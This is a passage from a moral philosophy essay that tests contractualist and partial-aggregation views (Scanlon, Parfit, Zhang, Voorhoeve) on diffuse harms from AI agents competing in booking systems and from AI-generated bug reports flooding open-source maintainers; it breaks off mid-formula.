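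The workload then grew even though the reports improved. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, note that the confirmed share had recovered to around 16 percent by April. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, dates what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March. Reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, he was working more than ever before, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, he counted thirteen curl vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with the next release, more than for any previous release.

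Other projects show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Counting undisclosed use would make the share higher. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Maintainers still had to check carefully. They rejected 24 percent of the AI-generated reproducers, which are meant to trigger the bug on demand, compared with 5 percent of the others.

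The burden falls very unevenly. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed code changes that maintainers had marked as AI slop. They found 1,786, from 1,074 contributors, most of whom had sent only one. Two projects received 42 percent of the total, while half of the 76 affected projects had fewer than five each. Some of that concentration may reflect which maintainers use the label, but it is still striking how many people sent a single bad submission to the same few projects.

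Maintainers can protect themselves by shutting strangers out, which moves some of the harm to honest newcomers. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined 294 projects and estimated that maintainers accepted submissions from one-time contributors 18 percent less often after the start of 2025 than earlier trends predicted. Other changes in 2025 could also have contributed to this drop. But Afroz and colleagues collected accounts consistent with the estimate, including one from an organisation that had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years.

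Contractualism can deal with the maintainer's complaint much more easily than with the contestants' losses. Each sender may take up only an hour of her time, but all of those hours come out of her evenings, so her complaint doesn't depend on adding up different people's burdens. It is also stronger than a sender's complaint about having to check a report before submitting it. Liu and colleagues showed that checking is feasible by reproducing and verifying 53 AI-found bugs before reporting them. Maintainers confirmed about 70 percent of these, compared with 26 percent of all the reports in the study.

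One reply is that she could stop reading. Stenberg concedes that curl's team could ignore the reports, but says they feel responsible for software they helped put on so many devices. It would be odd if their complaint no longer counted because they were too conscientious to stop reading.

The improved reports are a harder problem. A person whose device is open to attack has a powerful reason to reject any principle that stops people from reporting genuine flaws, and that reason may well outweigh a maintainer's lost evenings. The maintainer can reasonably object to doing all the checking for people who send her guesses, but it is less clear that she can reasonably object to receiving many accurate reports, even though they may exhaust her just as much.

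The clerk's complaint also depends on how few people share the work. Suppose the booking system has one clerk. Each of the million agents sends a query once a month, and one query in a thousand needs ten minutes of her attention. That is about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job. If the agents start asking every day, she has thirty people's work and an overwhelming complaint. The office could hire another 29 clerks at $50,000 a year each, which would cost each of the million users $1.45 a year. The clerk would then work normal hours, the agents would send as many queries as before, and the largest remaining complaint would be a user's complaint about that charge.

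## Adding up burdens within one life

The maintainer and the clerk have strong complaints because every report and every query takes time from the same person. Users of the booking system can make a similar, less obvious complaint. Each user waits very slightly longer because of each of the nearly one million other users' agents. The individualist restriction allows her to add up all these delays to herself, though not to include her neighbours' waiting time.

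### What a principle does to a whole life

Scanlon has allowed this kind of addition since 1998. As Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon's theory lets a person combine several grounds for objecting to the same principle into one stronger objection. A principle also covers a range of situations, so she can count all its effects on her over the years.

She can also count what many other people do to her. In *Nonlegislative Justification*, the legal philosopher Liam Murphy quotes a passage from the 1998 book in which Scanlon includes "the consequences of general performance or nonperformance" of the acts in question. To test a permission, a contractualist therefore imagines that people generally accept it and asks how each person's life would go.

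In the 2025 paper, Scanlon calls this adding up within a life *intrapersonal aggregation*, and points out that small harms from many people add up for the person who suffers them, as do small sacrifices for the person who has to make them. For example, someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised might have to jump in again and again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same worry about Scanlon's own principle of rescue, which requires people to prevent something very bad if the sacrifice is slight or moderate. A person who kept meeting emergencies could soon make a very large total sacrifice through a series of moderate ones. According to Murphy, Scanlon's answer is that the principle has to take account of what the person has already sacrificed.

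People also want assurance, which no single act can give or take away. In Scanlon's example, we want other people to stay out of our homes and want to be confident that they will. Similarly, a user of the booking system might want to know that a free appointment will still be there after she checks her diary.

### One extra move

Suppose each agent can make one extra move in the booking system, such as holding a second appointment while its principal decides between the two. The move saves the principal 10 minutes. It takes a total of 15 minutes from the other 999,999 users, or about 0.9 milliseconds each.

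A principle that covers only this move passes the test easily, because the principal would lose 10 minutes under a ban, more than 600,000 times what anyone else loses if the agent goes ahead. The same is true of each later agent's move, including the millionth.

But if every agent makes the move, each principal gains 10 minutes from her own agent and loses 0.9 milliseconds to each of the others, which comes to 15 minutes. She ends up 5 minutes worse off than she would be under a ban, and so does everyone else. In the notation used earlier:

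max c(permission) = 5 minutes, and max c(ban) = 0

Anyone can therefore reasonably reject the permission. A utilitarian would also reject it, but because the million users lose five million minutes in total. The two theories give the same verdict here because everyone is in the same position, so the average loss is also each person's loss.

Losing five minutes is only a small grievance against the permission, but nobody has a grievance against the ban. That would change if the ban were a nuisance to obey, because the sacrifices a rule requires count in the same way as the harms it prevents. If each principal had to spend six minutes proving that her agent had complied, she would be a minute worse off under the ban than under the permission.

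The sum also depends on the delays falling on the same wait. They do in a queue, and waiting 15 minutes longer is a real loss. If the milliseconds were scattered over a million different web pages, she probably would not have lost 15 minutes in any sense that mattered to her. The example also depends on the move still saving 10 minutes when everyone makes it, which it might not do in a contest for a fixed number of places.

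A principal might still say that she wants her 10 minutes. Scanlon answers a similar point when he discusses Parfit's case in which Grey could give up an organ and lose a few years of life so that White could live for many more. Parfit thinks that Scanlon's theory requires Grey to give the organ, because White has more to gain. Scanlon replies that a right to demand organs would be worth less to White than it seems, because once White had the organ, someone who needed it even more could demand it from him. Scanlon compares this to Kant's example of a person who borrows money on a false promise to repay it, which works only while most people's promises can be trusted. The principal who defends the extra move makes a similar mistake if she counts what the permission does for her and forgets that it gives a million other people the same permission.

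### Winners who change and winners who don't

In most competitions, only a few people gain. Suppose the same million people use 500 booking services in a year, such as those for passports and tennis courts. In each service, the agents' extra moves save 100 people 60 minutes each and take 1 minute from everyone, including those 100.

A principle that covers only one of these services passes. A winner's complaint against a ban is the 59 minutes she would otherwise gain overall, while nobody else loses more than a minute if the moves go ahead. Pairwise comparison therefore permits the moves, even though the users as a group lose 994,000 minutes.

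Now take a permission that covers all 500 services, and suppose that chance decides the winners each time. The expected results for the year are:

| Services won | Number of people | Minutes lost over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 951,200 | 500 |
| One | 47,600 | 440 |
| Two | 1,200 | 380 |
| Three | 20 | 320 |

About 95 percent of people never win, and they each lose more than eight hours. Even the winners would have been better off under a ban, because someone would have to win nine times to come out ahead, and the chance that anyone does is negligible. People can therefore reasonably reject the broad permission, although they could not reasonably reject any of the 500 narrow ones taken separately.

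If the same 100 people win every time, perhaps because they have faster agents, the broad permission passes too. Each of them gains 29,500 minutes over the year, or about 490 hours. Everyone else loses 500 minutes, just like the people who never win in the random version, but each winner has a much larger complaint against a ban. Adding within a life doesn't help the losers because it also adds up the winners' gains. The ratio between the two complaints is 59 to 1 whether there is one service or 500.

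The same result follows if one person can count on winning only 17 of the 500 services, since that person would gain 520 minutes overall, which is more than anybody loses. Under strict pairwise comparison, one such person is enough to preserve the permission for everyone. The argument from burdens within a life is therefore much more fragile than the random example suggests. It works when people take turns winning or when nobody wins often, but a modest, reliable advantage for one person can defeat it.

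### Before and after the draw

When the winners are random, the verdict on a single service depends on when people make their complaints. Suikkanen explains that contractualists disagree about this. On the *ex ante* view, people object to a principle because of the prospects it gives them beforehand. On the *ex post* view, they object because of how their lives turn out under it.

For the full year of random draws, the permission is wrong on both views. They give different answers for one service. Before the draw, each user is certain to lose a minute and has a one in 10,000 chance of saving an hour, which is worth about a third of a second. Everyone therefore has a complaint against the permission, and nobody has one against the ban. After the draw, a winner can complain that a ban would have deprived her of a net saving of 59 minutes.

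The ex ante view looks better here, because a permission can't pass just by being split into small enough pieces. But it has trouble with other cases, such as one that Suikkanen describes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. In it, 100 labourers are about to work in a field that contains a mine. Only one villager can remove it, and she would catch pneumonia. The mine is certain to injure one labourer, ten times as badly as the pneumonia would harm her. But each labourer faces only a 1 percent risk, so his complaint beforehand is a tenth as strong as the villager's, and the ex ante view permits her to leave the mine there. Moreau objects that we already know one labourer will be badly hurt. She thinks his complaint should count in full, even though we don't know who he is.

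By the same reasoning, the 100 future winners in a booking service should count in full. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, replies with an example about vaccines. One vaccine would certainly save a child's life but paralyse one of her legs. The other would probably protect her completely, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it would fail and she would die. Frick thinks that if she took the second and died, she would have no complaint, because the risk was sensible. He finds it strange that she should have a complaint merely because a million other children took the same risk and some of them were bound to die.

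Frick accepts that some rules give everyone good prospects and are still intolerable. A rule that drafted a few people at random for painful medical experiments might improve everyone's chances of a long life. He therefore adds a test that divides a rule into stages. A rule passes only if people could justify what they do at each stage to everyone affected at that time. The rule about experiments fails at the stage where a doctor has to justify the experiment to the person undergoing it. A ban on extra moves seems to pass if agents have to decide whether to make a move before anyone knows who will win, because the ban doesn't worsen anyone's prospects at that point. If some principals already know that their agents will win, the ban may fail at that stage, which is another reason to treat random and regular winners differently.

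Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people complain after the event, but can add the risks they lived under to the harms they suffered. This would strengthen the losers' complaint about a single service, since the odds were so poor, though it is hard to say whether by enough. Suikkanen points out that his theory can match almost any view about such cases, depending on how much weight it gives to risk, and he considers this an advantage. But the theory therefore can't settle the question about a single service until someone has decided how much weight risk should have.

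### Where a principle should stop

The verdicts so far have depended heavily on the principle's breadth, so one could object that a contractualist can get whatever verdict she likes by broadening or narrowing it.

Pairwise comparison can lead in a circle. Suppose all 500 services start with random winners and a ban on extra moves. After the event, a winner in the first service could complain that she lost 59 minutes because of the ban, while an exception would have made the others lose only one each. So the first service gets an exception. The same argument justifies an exception for the second service, and so on up to the last. Everyone then lives under the broad permission, which all of them can reject in favour of a complete ban. The ex ante view avoids this circle because none of the exceptions would improve anybody's prospects.

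In the 1998 book, Scanlon gives a practical reason for preferring broad principles, which is that finer distinctions create uncertainty and make people gather more information before they know what a principle requires. Murphy thinks this is a good reason for a legislator but irrelevant to whether one person may treat another in a certain way. The reason is also weaker when the rules are for software, since an agent could look up 500 rules faster than a person could read one.

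A better answer comes from a footnote in the 2025 paper, in which Scanlon considers driving through Harvard Square at 5am every Wednesday. If everyone did this, the traffic would be terrible, but there is nothing wrong with doing it. He argues that we should test the driver's view of what counts as a good enough reason. If everyone accepted convenience or habit as a good enough reason to drive there then, there would be no problem, presumably because so few people would find it convenient.

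How broadly a principle applies then depends on the reason for the act. A loyal agent makes an extra move at the clinic because it helps its principal. That is also a reason to make one at the tennis club, so anyone who accepts this reason for one service has to accept it for all 500, unless the services differ in a way that matters. An urgent medical need might be such a difference, but being first on a list is not. This blocks the first step of the circle, because any reason for excepting the first service also applies to the other 499.

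It also prevents the opposite trick of hiding a harmful permission inside a popular one. Suppose a principle lets agents make extra moves and also requires them to cancel appointments their principals no longer need, and the cancellations save everyone 600 minutes a year. Even people who never win would be 100 minutes better off than they are now. But they could propose a principle that keeps the cancellations and drops the extra moves, which would leave them 600 minutes better off. There is good reason to separate the two, because a cancellation frees a place for someone else while an extra move takes one away.

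*Generic Moral Grounding (2020)* points out a remaining difficulty. The general reasons behind contractualist principles apply in only some of the cases that the principles cover, so the principles seem to go too far. For example, a ban on holding a second appointment would apply even at three in the morning, when nobody else wants one. The ban could make an exception for quiet periods, since an agent could easily check how busy the system was. Murphy compares decisions of this kind to the way judges work with precedents, treating some differences between cases as important and ignoring others. This takes judgment, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about which differences matter, but they will have to give reasons for their choices, so the choices are not arbitrary.

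### What other people are actually doing

Murphy's main objection is that moral philosophers should not reason like legislators. Legislators can ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule because most people will follow it once it is passed, but a philosopher who thinks up a rule has no such power. Murphy imagines someone who works out the ideal zoning code for his neighbourhood and tells his neighbours that their legal building work is immoral because it breaks the code. The neighbours would be right to ignore him, however good his code was.

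It makes sense to ask a child who is about to throw paper out of a car window onto a clean street, "What if everyone did that?", because other people are keeping the street clean and the child would be taking advantage of them. Murphy argues that the question loses its force on a street where everybody litters.

He would instead ask what reasons people have for and against an act in their actual circumstances. He still allows some adding up within a life, because a person who accepts a principle today should be ready to follow it whenever a similar case arises. But he would leave out the effects of everyone else accepting it too, which make up nearly all of the burden when harm is diffuse. If one agent made the 10-minute move from the earlier example in 500 different services, it would save its principal 83 hours over the year, and each of the other users would lose less than half a second.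 Nobody would have much of a complaint against that agent. Murphy might object to it on other grounds, since he thinks that looking after people's welfare is a shared duty that this sort of justification between individuals doesn't cover.

Part of his objection depends on whether the practice is already common. If nearly every agent makes extra moves, people are already waiting the 15 minutes, and only the relief that a ban would bring is hypothetical. If one agent alone held back, its principal would lose 10 minutes and each of the other users would save 0.9 milliseconds. So the users have a genuine complaint about the practice, but it doesn't follow that any one agent should stop.

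Scanlon has moved some way towards this position. In the 2025 paper he says he had previously overlooked how often such cases depend on an established norm. Where people already follow a fair and necessary norm against polluting, breaking it is wrong, even if one person's pollution does almost no harm. The harm that everyone's pollution would do to each person explains why the norm is justified.

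Where there is no such norm, he thinks a person should make some effort to get one established, for example by saying publicly that one is needed and that she would comply with it. Doing the right thing quietly by herself is not enough. He leaves open how much effort she owes, but suggests that it would at least be wrong to give no weight to the reasons for having a norm. This rules out the attitude behind the permissive principle, which disregards the combined effect entirely. But a requirement to help establish a norm is much less demanding than a duty to hold back alone. A principal could let her agent go on making extra moves while she campaigned for a rule against them, just as a driver might take the fast road to work and vote for a toll on it. It is a further question what she owes if only some people follow the rule.

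Murphy's objection has less force when applied to the companies that supply the agents and the offices that run booking systems. He accepts that lawmakers can use a test like Scanlon's to decide which rules to enact, since they can expect people to follow those rules. A company that sets the default behaviour of a million agents is in much the same position. If it turned on the extra move for all of them, each user would lose five minutes and could object without imagining that anyone was behaving differently.

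## Small losses spread over many lives

Users have a weaker objection when the gains go to a few people who can count on receiving them. Suppose 100 principals have much stronger agents than anyone else in the booking system. Their agents' extra moves save each principal 60 minutes and make a million other users lose one minute each.

The million users lose almost two years between them, while the 100 winners save about four days. Every minute saved costs other people 167 minutes. But strict pairwise comparison considers only one person on each side:

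max c(permission) = 1 minute, and max c(ban) = 60 minutes

The permission therefore stands, and it would stand even if eight billion people each lost a minute. Under strict comparison, banning the strong agents would also be wrong, because a winner can reasonably reject the ban. A booking office that imposed one to spare a million people the wait would wrong her.

### Jack and the million

Parfit thought that verdicts like this were a reason to give up the individualist restriction. He imagined doctors choosing whom to treat. Jack and a number of other patients are all 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives. In each of two cases, the doctors can either treat Jack alone or use a treatment that does less for each person but helps many more people. The patients would die at these ages:

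| | Jack | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Case One: no treatment | 30 | 70 |
| Case One: treat Jack | 70 | 70 |
| Case One: treat the others | 30 | 75 |
| Case Two: no treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Case Two: treat Jack | 70 | 30 |
| Case Two: treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

Pairwise comparison favours treating Jack alone in both cases. In Case Two, he would lose 35 years if the doctors treated everyone, while each of the others would lose five if the doctors treated only him. Pairwise comparison therefore implies that he should live to 70 even if a million other people die at 30 as a result, which Parfit calls "clearly false". Parfit finds it fairly plausible to put Jack first in Case One, even against twenty or more others, but not against an unlimited number.

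The cases differ in how badly off the other patients are. In Case One, Jack would die 40 years before any of them, but in Case Two, Jack and the others would all die equally young. Parfit concludes that the restriction gets Case One roughly right for the wrong reason. He thinks utilitarians are right to count people but wrong to think it makes no difference how benefits are distributed among them.

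He therefore proposes that contractualists drop the restriction, so that each person in a group can appeal to the group's total benefit. He also proposes giving people stronger claims the worse off they are, which he calls the Contractualist Priority View. Unlike a utilitarian, Parfit would still treat everyone in Case Two if there were only six people besides Jack, even though this would add 35 years of life in total and treating Jack alone would add 40.

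In the booking example, if the losers can appeal to their total loss, their claim far outweighs the winners', because they lose 1,000,000 minutes and the 100 winners gain 6,000. Giving priority to the worse off makes little difference, because nobody in the example is badly off. If the winners have strong agents because they are rich, this priority strengthens the case for a ban. It could justify the permission only if a winner's minute counted for more than 167 of anyone else's, as it might if the winners were in severe pain and waiting for treatment.

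It is less clear that Parfit would let the losers appeal to such a total. He describes the benefits to Jack's fellow patients as coming "in significant amounts of five years per person", and a minute is not a significant amount. If minutes do count, the transmitter room case becomes a problem again. Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh Jones, but a World Cup audience could still be large enough.

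### Scanlon's change of mind

By 2025, Scanlon had accepted part of this criticism. He now thinks it was a mistake to rule out all adding across lives. He used to see the problem as a clash with common sense, since his theory seemed unable to explain why a lifeguard should save five people rather than one. He now thinks that ruling out adding also conflicted with contractualism itself, which is supposed to take everyone's reasons into account. The verdict of 60 minutes against one depends on the strict pairwise comparison he has since abandoned, and what the revised theory implies is a separate question.

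One possible defence of the strong agents comes from what Parfit called the Greater Burden Claim. This is Scanlon's claim that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because of a burden on you if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on others. It seems to mean that nobody can object to losing one minute when a ban would make someone else lose 60.

Scanlon replies that the burdens in this claim were meant to include the general effects of living under a principle. Under most principles, a person might sometimes gain and sometimes sacrifice, so she can begin by asking whether she would accept both for her own sake. In the booking system, she would refuse to give up a minute on 10,000 occasions to gain an hour on one. If everyone would refuse this trade for themselves, nobody has much of a case for imposing it on others.

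This argument works well when chance picks the winners, but people who know they will always win benefit greatly from the permission, so the losers need an argument that also works against these constant winners.

Scanlon's argument about the swimmers on two rocks offers one, if it can be extended from equal burdens to unequal ones.

Suppose that 60 lost minutes counterbalance one lost hour. If a loser wants to reject the permission, the 100 hours that the winners would lose under a ban count against her. But the lost minutes of 6,000 other losers counterbalance those hours, so nothing opposes her own reason to save a minute. If a winner wants to reject the ban, 6,000 lost minutes counterbalance her hour and the other 99, and another 994,000 people still have a reason to want the ban. The permission is therefore wrong after all, and the ban is not.

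That extension goes beyond anything Scanlon says, and he might resist it. Strictly speaking, the loser's complaint is still her own, because she objects only to losing her own minute. But it is odd that such a weak reason could defeat a permission that saves other people an hour, and it could do so only if there were other losers too.

The argument also assumes that a minute is relevant when someone else could save an hour. For Scanlon, that depends partly on the relationships between the people involved. The booking office has obligations to all its users, much as the television company has to its viewers, and an hour's convenience matters far less than Jones's pain. So the office, at least, has good reason to count the minutes.

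### A complaint about being undervalued

There may be a way to count the losers that gives each of them a stronger complaint than a lost minute. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, distinguishes the reasons that justify a rule from the considerations people must weigh when they follow it. The individualist restriction applies only to the justifying reasons, so individuals could have reasons of their own for wanting a rule that takes numbers into account.

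The reason Zhang has in mind is that everyone wants equal consideration. Suppose a rescuer saves A and leaves B and C to die. B can object on her own behalf to how little the rescuer valued her life, since the rescuer was willing to let two people die for A's sake but not even one for hers. Her complaint grows stronger as her group gets larger, because the rescuer has then given up more lives for A. Zhang thinks people should count in proportion to what they have at stake, so someone with half as much at stake should count for about half as much.

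In the booking example, an office that keeps the permission sacrifices a million minutes to save 100 winners an hour each. A loser has a sixtieth as much at stake as a winner, so the office should be willing to sacrifice a sixtieth as much to protect her, or about 16,700 minutes. A ban would protect her, and the winners would lose only 6,000 minutes, so she can complain that the office undervalues her.

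Zhang does not give a numerical rule. If we take proportion this literally, the losers would have this complaint only if there were more than 360,000 of them, whereas simple addition would favour a ban once there were more than 6,000. The number of losers would still matter, but the rule would favour the people with more at stake much more heavily than a utilitarian would.

According to Zhang, some interests get no consideration at all. In Zhang's example, a stamp collector needs $900 for a rare stamp and would inherit the money if his uncle died. His interest in the stamp gives him no reason to kill his uncle, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh, because the value of the uncle's life *disables* that interest. Zhang holds that a life also disables other people's interest in avoiding headaches, so preventing headaches, however many, could not justify letting someone die.

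Two examples involving a Rembrandt show what he means. A parent struggling to provide for her family sells the painting to a buyer known to want it destroyed. She may have underestimated how valuable it is. Someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table has made a worse mistake, because he does not understand what kind of value it has.

Comparing a minute of one person's time with an hour of another's does not seem to be a mistake like that. Nobody disrespects a winner's hour by asking what other people lose for it. On Zhang's view, the minutes should therefore still count in the booking system, although headaches stop counting when a life is at stake.

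However, the loser's new complaint depends on a total that is not hers. Zhang would reply that the total only shows how much the office values each person. He compares this to setting aside half as much money to save B's life as to save A's, which would plainly give B a complaint. The comparison is less convincing when the office kept the permission because the winners had 60 times as much at stake. Someone who has lost a minute may wonder whether she has been slighted. Still, if the argument works, it explains whom the permission wrongs, since each of the million losers has her own complaint.

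### Before anyone knows her place

In Suikkanen's 2004 defence of contractualism, people choose principles before they know what position they will be in. Suppose rescuers face a thousand accidents, and in each they can save either one person or two others. If they toss a coin each time, they will save about 1,500 of the 3,000 people in danger. If they always save the two, they will save 2,000. Each person therefore has a better chance of survival if rescuers save the larger group, which gives her a reason of her own to want them to do so.

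A user who did not know whether she would have a strong agent would choose the ban, just as she would before a random draw. But the 100 winners know who they are, and contractualists do not usually ask people to ignore that knowledge.

Suikkanen has a second argument that does not require ignorance. If rescuers always ignored a large group when someone else was slightly more badly hurt, people would live in fear of accidents. They could add this fear to their injuries when they objected, because both would be burdens within one life. But Suikkanen points out that people do not fear harms below a certain size, so the argument cannot help in the booking system, where the harm is a lost minute.

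The Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can avoid adding across lives. On the ex ante view, each person will want the principle with the best prospects for her, which will usually also be the one with the best total. On the ex post view, whoever is badly hurt can reject almost any principle that allowed the risk. This view would forbid most of ordinary life, because activities such as building a bridge put somebody's life at risk.

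Fried discusses only risks of physical injury, but the first half of her argument also fits a booking system with random winners. She allows for exceptions when people know beforehand that the risks are uneven. A system with fixed winners is one such exception, because the permission gives the winners excellent prospects and everyone else a terrible total. Contractualism remains clearly different from utilitarianism in this case, but its verdict is unappealing.

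She complains in her abstract that many contractualist principles amount to "aggregation by a different name". That fairly describes Scanlon's revised account if one minute each for 60 people always counterbalances an hour for one person, since it then rules out the permission whenever the losers' total is greater. The account would differ from utilitarianism mainly in how it decides which reasons are relevant. Scanlon acknowledges that the gap between the two has narrowed.

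### When nobody has much to lose

Much of the restriction's appeal comes from Jones's agony. Nobody in the booking system could lose more than an hour of convenience, so the same intuition may not apply.

One argument for the restriction is that nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment or a million lost minutes. This argument doesn't depend on how serious the burdens are, so if it were the main reason for rescuing Jones, it ought to be just as persuasive in defense of the strong agents, and it isn't. Suppose the office tells a winner that her agent must stop making extra moves because they take a minute from each of a million strangers. She might be annoyed, but she would have no great reason to feel sacrificed, whereas Jones would have every reason to feel that way if the rescuers left him there until the match ended.

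This suggests that the severity of Jones's pain matters most in the transmitter room. Parfit can explain the difference by saying that Jones is much worse off than the viewers, although very large audiences remain a problem for his view. Zhang can say that Jones's pain disables the viewers' interest in the match, whereas an hour's convenience does not disable any interest. Strict pairwise comparison treats the two cases alike.

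A defender of the restriction could reply that people are bad at judging huge numbers of tiny losses, and that losing a minute doesn't matter. But the strict comparison gives the same verdict when the losses are larger. Suppose the million users each lose 59 minutes so that 100 people can gain 60. The strongest complaint is still the one against the ban, even though the users now lose 112 years in total. Losing 59 minutes does matter, and hardly anyone would think that one extra minute for each of 100 people made up for a million such losses. Even in 1998 Scanlon suggested that numbers might count when burdens were this close in size, which would let him avoid the verdict about 59 minutes but not the original one.

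The restriction might also protect people from officials who would take something from a few whenever many could gain a little. A winner who gives up an hour today may worry about what officials will take from her tomorrow by the same reasoning. This worry is a good reason for a firm rule against imposing severe burdens on a few people for the convenience of many, but it doesn't justify protecting an hour's convenience just as firmly. A rule against only severe burdens would still let the office ban the extra moves.

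### Damage that wrongs nobody

A contractualist could also say that the strong agents wrong nobody but still do something bad. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to each other. As Parfit notes, Scanlon believes that outcomes can be *impersonally* bad, meaning bad apart from anyone's particular complaint, and that people can have strong reasons to prevent them. Scanlon thinks an animal's pain gives people a reason to relieve it, and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault. A net loss of 994,000 minutes might be bad in the same impersonal way.

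Scanlon mentions a hybrid view of this kind, which he attributes to the philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé. On this view, if a lifeguard has to choose between saving one swimmer and saving several, he wrongs nobody either way, but he should save the larger group because that does the most good. Contractualists could then agree that numbers matter without changing their account of what people owe to each other. They could say that the theory was never meant to settle every question about what to do.

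This solution works less well for the booking system. The swimmers' complaints are equally strong, so the amount of good can settle the matter without overriding anyone. In the booking system, under strict pairwise comparison, a winner's complaint about the ban is stronger than any loser's complaint about the permission. The ban therefore wrongs her, and impersonal value would have to justify wronging her. Parfit describes a version of Scanlon's theory in which an act that is wrong in the contractualist sense may still be justified if it prevents things from going much worse. It is hard to say whether a million lost minutes are bad enough to justify the ban.

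Zhang thinks individualists should not rely on impersonal value to deal with numbers. Helping other people is central to what we owe them, so a theory of what we owe each other is incomplete if it needs impersonal value to explain whom to help. Relying on impersonal value also leaves the people in the larger group without a complaint when the lifeguard ignores them, although each seems to have been wronged.

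Impersonal value is more useful when there is nobody to wrong. For example, loyal agents might book so many hikers into a remote nature reserve that the foot traffic gradually kills a rare moss. The hikers don't notice the moss, and nobody else comes to see it. Scanlon could say that there is a serious reason to protect the moss, but not that the hikers owe it to anyone to stay away. A contractualist who wants to limit the bookings has to appeal to a part of morality outside Scanlon's theory.

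Zhang points out that impersonal value can give people personal reasons. If someone proposed to turn the Grand Canyon into a rubbish dump, a person who wanted to visit it would have her own reason to object, because part of the canyon's value is that it is worth seeing. In the same way, a botanist who hoped to study the moss would have a complaint against the hikers' agents. If the moss is valuable but nobody will ever care to see it, the only reason to protect it is impersonal.

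Damage to a shared resource also does not always wrong the people who later live with it. Parfit imagines a community choosing an energy policy that slightly benefits its members but greatly reduces the quality of life more than a century later. The policy also affects which people are born. Those who live with its effects have lives worth living and would not have existed under the other policy, so they cannot say that the chosen policy made them worse off. The same could be true if agents gradually drained an underground water supply and so changed where people lived and whom they had children with.

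Parfit thinks that contractualists should respond by letting people reject principles that make things go much worse, even if nobody in particular bears the loss. Scanlon had ruled this out in 1998, arguing that impersonal reasons are by definition not a form of concern that people owe to other individuals. Parfit accepts that Scanlon can define his own contractualist sense of "wrong" this way. But the definition leaves open whether the selfish energy policy is wrong in other senses, such as being blameworthy or giving the people who chose it reason for remorse.

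## Partial aggregation

Many people would rather add up different people's losses only some of the time, a position between strict pairwise comparison, which never adds up the small losses of the million, and utilitarianism, which always does. Suppose a hospital can either save one person's life or prevent a number of cases of paraplegia. It seems right to prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. But if the choice is between saving the life and preventing headaches, it seems right to save the life however many headaches there are.

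*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey in which 64 percent of 532 people answered this way. Another 31 percent would save the life in both cases, as strict pairwise comparison requires, and only 4 percent would give it up in both. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people already interested in the question were more likely to reply. He also cites the public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials who had ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for appendicitis.

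*Partial aggregation*, the view behind the majority's answers, holds that smaller claims may be added together against a larger one only if they are *relevant*, meaning close enough to it in size. Philosophers in this debate usually discuss claims to receive help, but a user's claim to keep her minute is as strong as her complaint against a permission to take it.

### From sore throats to a general rule

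Frances Kamm developed the idea in a 1993 book. In her best-known case, a rescuer can save A's life, or save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Scanlon borrowed from her in 1998 when he suggested that a lesser harm might be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one. If it is, the numbers on each side matter. Otherwise, the rescuer should always prevent the greater harm. Zhang complains that Scanlon never explained what makes a harm relevant, or how this kind of adding could be consistent with the individualist restriction.

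Kamm did offer an explanation, which Voorhoeve sets out approvingly in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*. Each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that will save a stranger's life. So someone with a sore throat could not put her own claim first even if she were the only sufferer, and neither could a million people like her. Losing an arm is different, because most people think she may keep her arm even if a stranger dies as a result. Kamm therefore wonders whether arms might add up against a life. Elsewhere she denies that 10,000 cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death, and Voorhoeve thinks it would be absurd for a public health service to act on that view.

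*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) sets out a general rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this rule, the right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

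Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough to weigh against a stranger's by imagining that he is the claimant and cares about himself as much as morality permits. The claim is relevant if he could then put it ahead of the stranger's. A person may use her own money to save herself from paraplegia rather than a stranger from death, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant to death, because she may not use the money to avoid a headache instead of saving the stranger.

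In Zhang's counterexample, many people have each promised B that they would save his life, even if they lost both arms doing so. None of them may now save her arms instead of his life, so their arms are irrelevant on Voorhoeve's test. This implies, implausibly, that a bystander should save B no matter how many of them would lose their arms. Voorhoeve could probably avoid this by asking what each person would be allowed to do if she had made no promise. Zhang prefers his own explanation, that the value of a life disables trivial interests but not serious ones.

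### A threshold of one tenth

The booking system shows what such a rule does to diffuse harm. Take a claim to be relevant if it is at least a tenth of the strongest competing claim. The figure is arbitrary, but any fixed ratio works in the same way. As before, 100 principals with strong agents each save 60 minutes, or 6,000 minutes in total, while a million other users lose time:

| Loss to each user | Minutes that count against the permission | Verdict |
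|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | Permission stands |
| 5 minutes 59 seconds | 0 | Permission stands |
| 6 minutes | 6,000,000 | Ban |

With a loss of l for each of N losers and a gain of g for each of M winners, the rule is:

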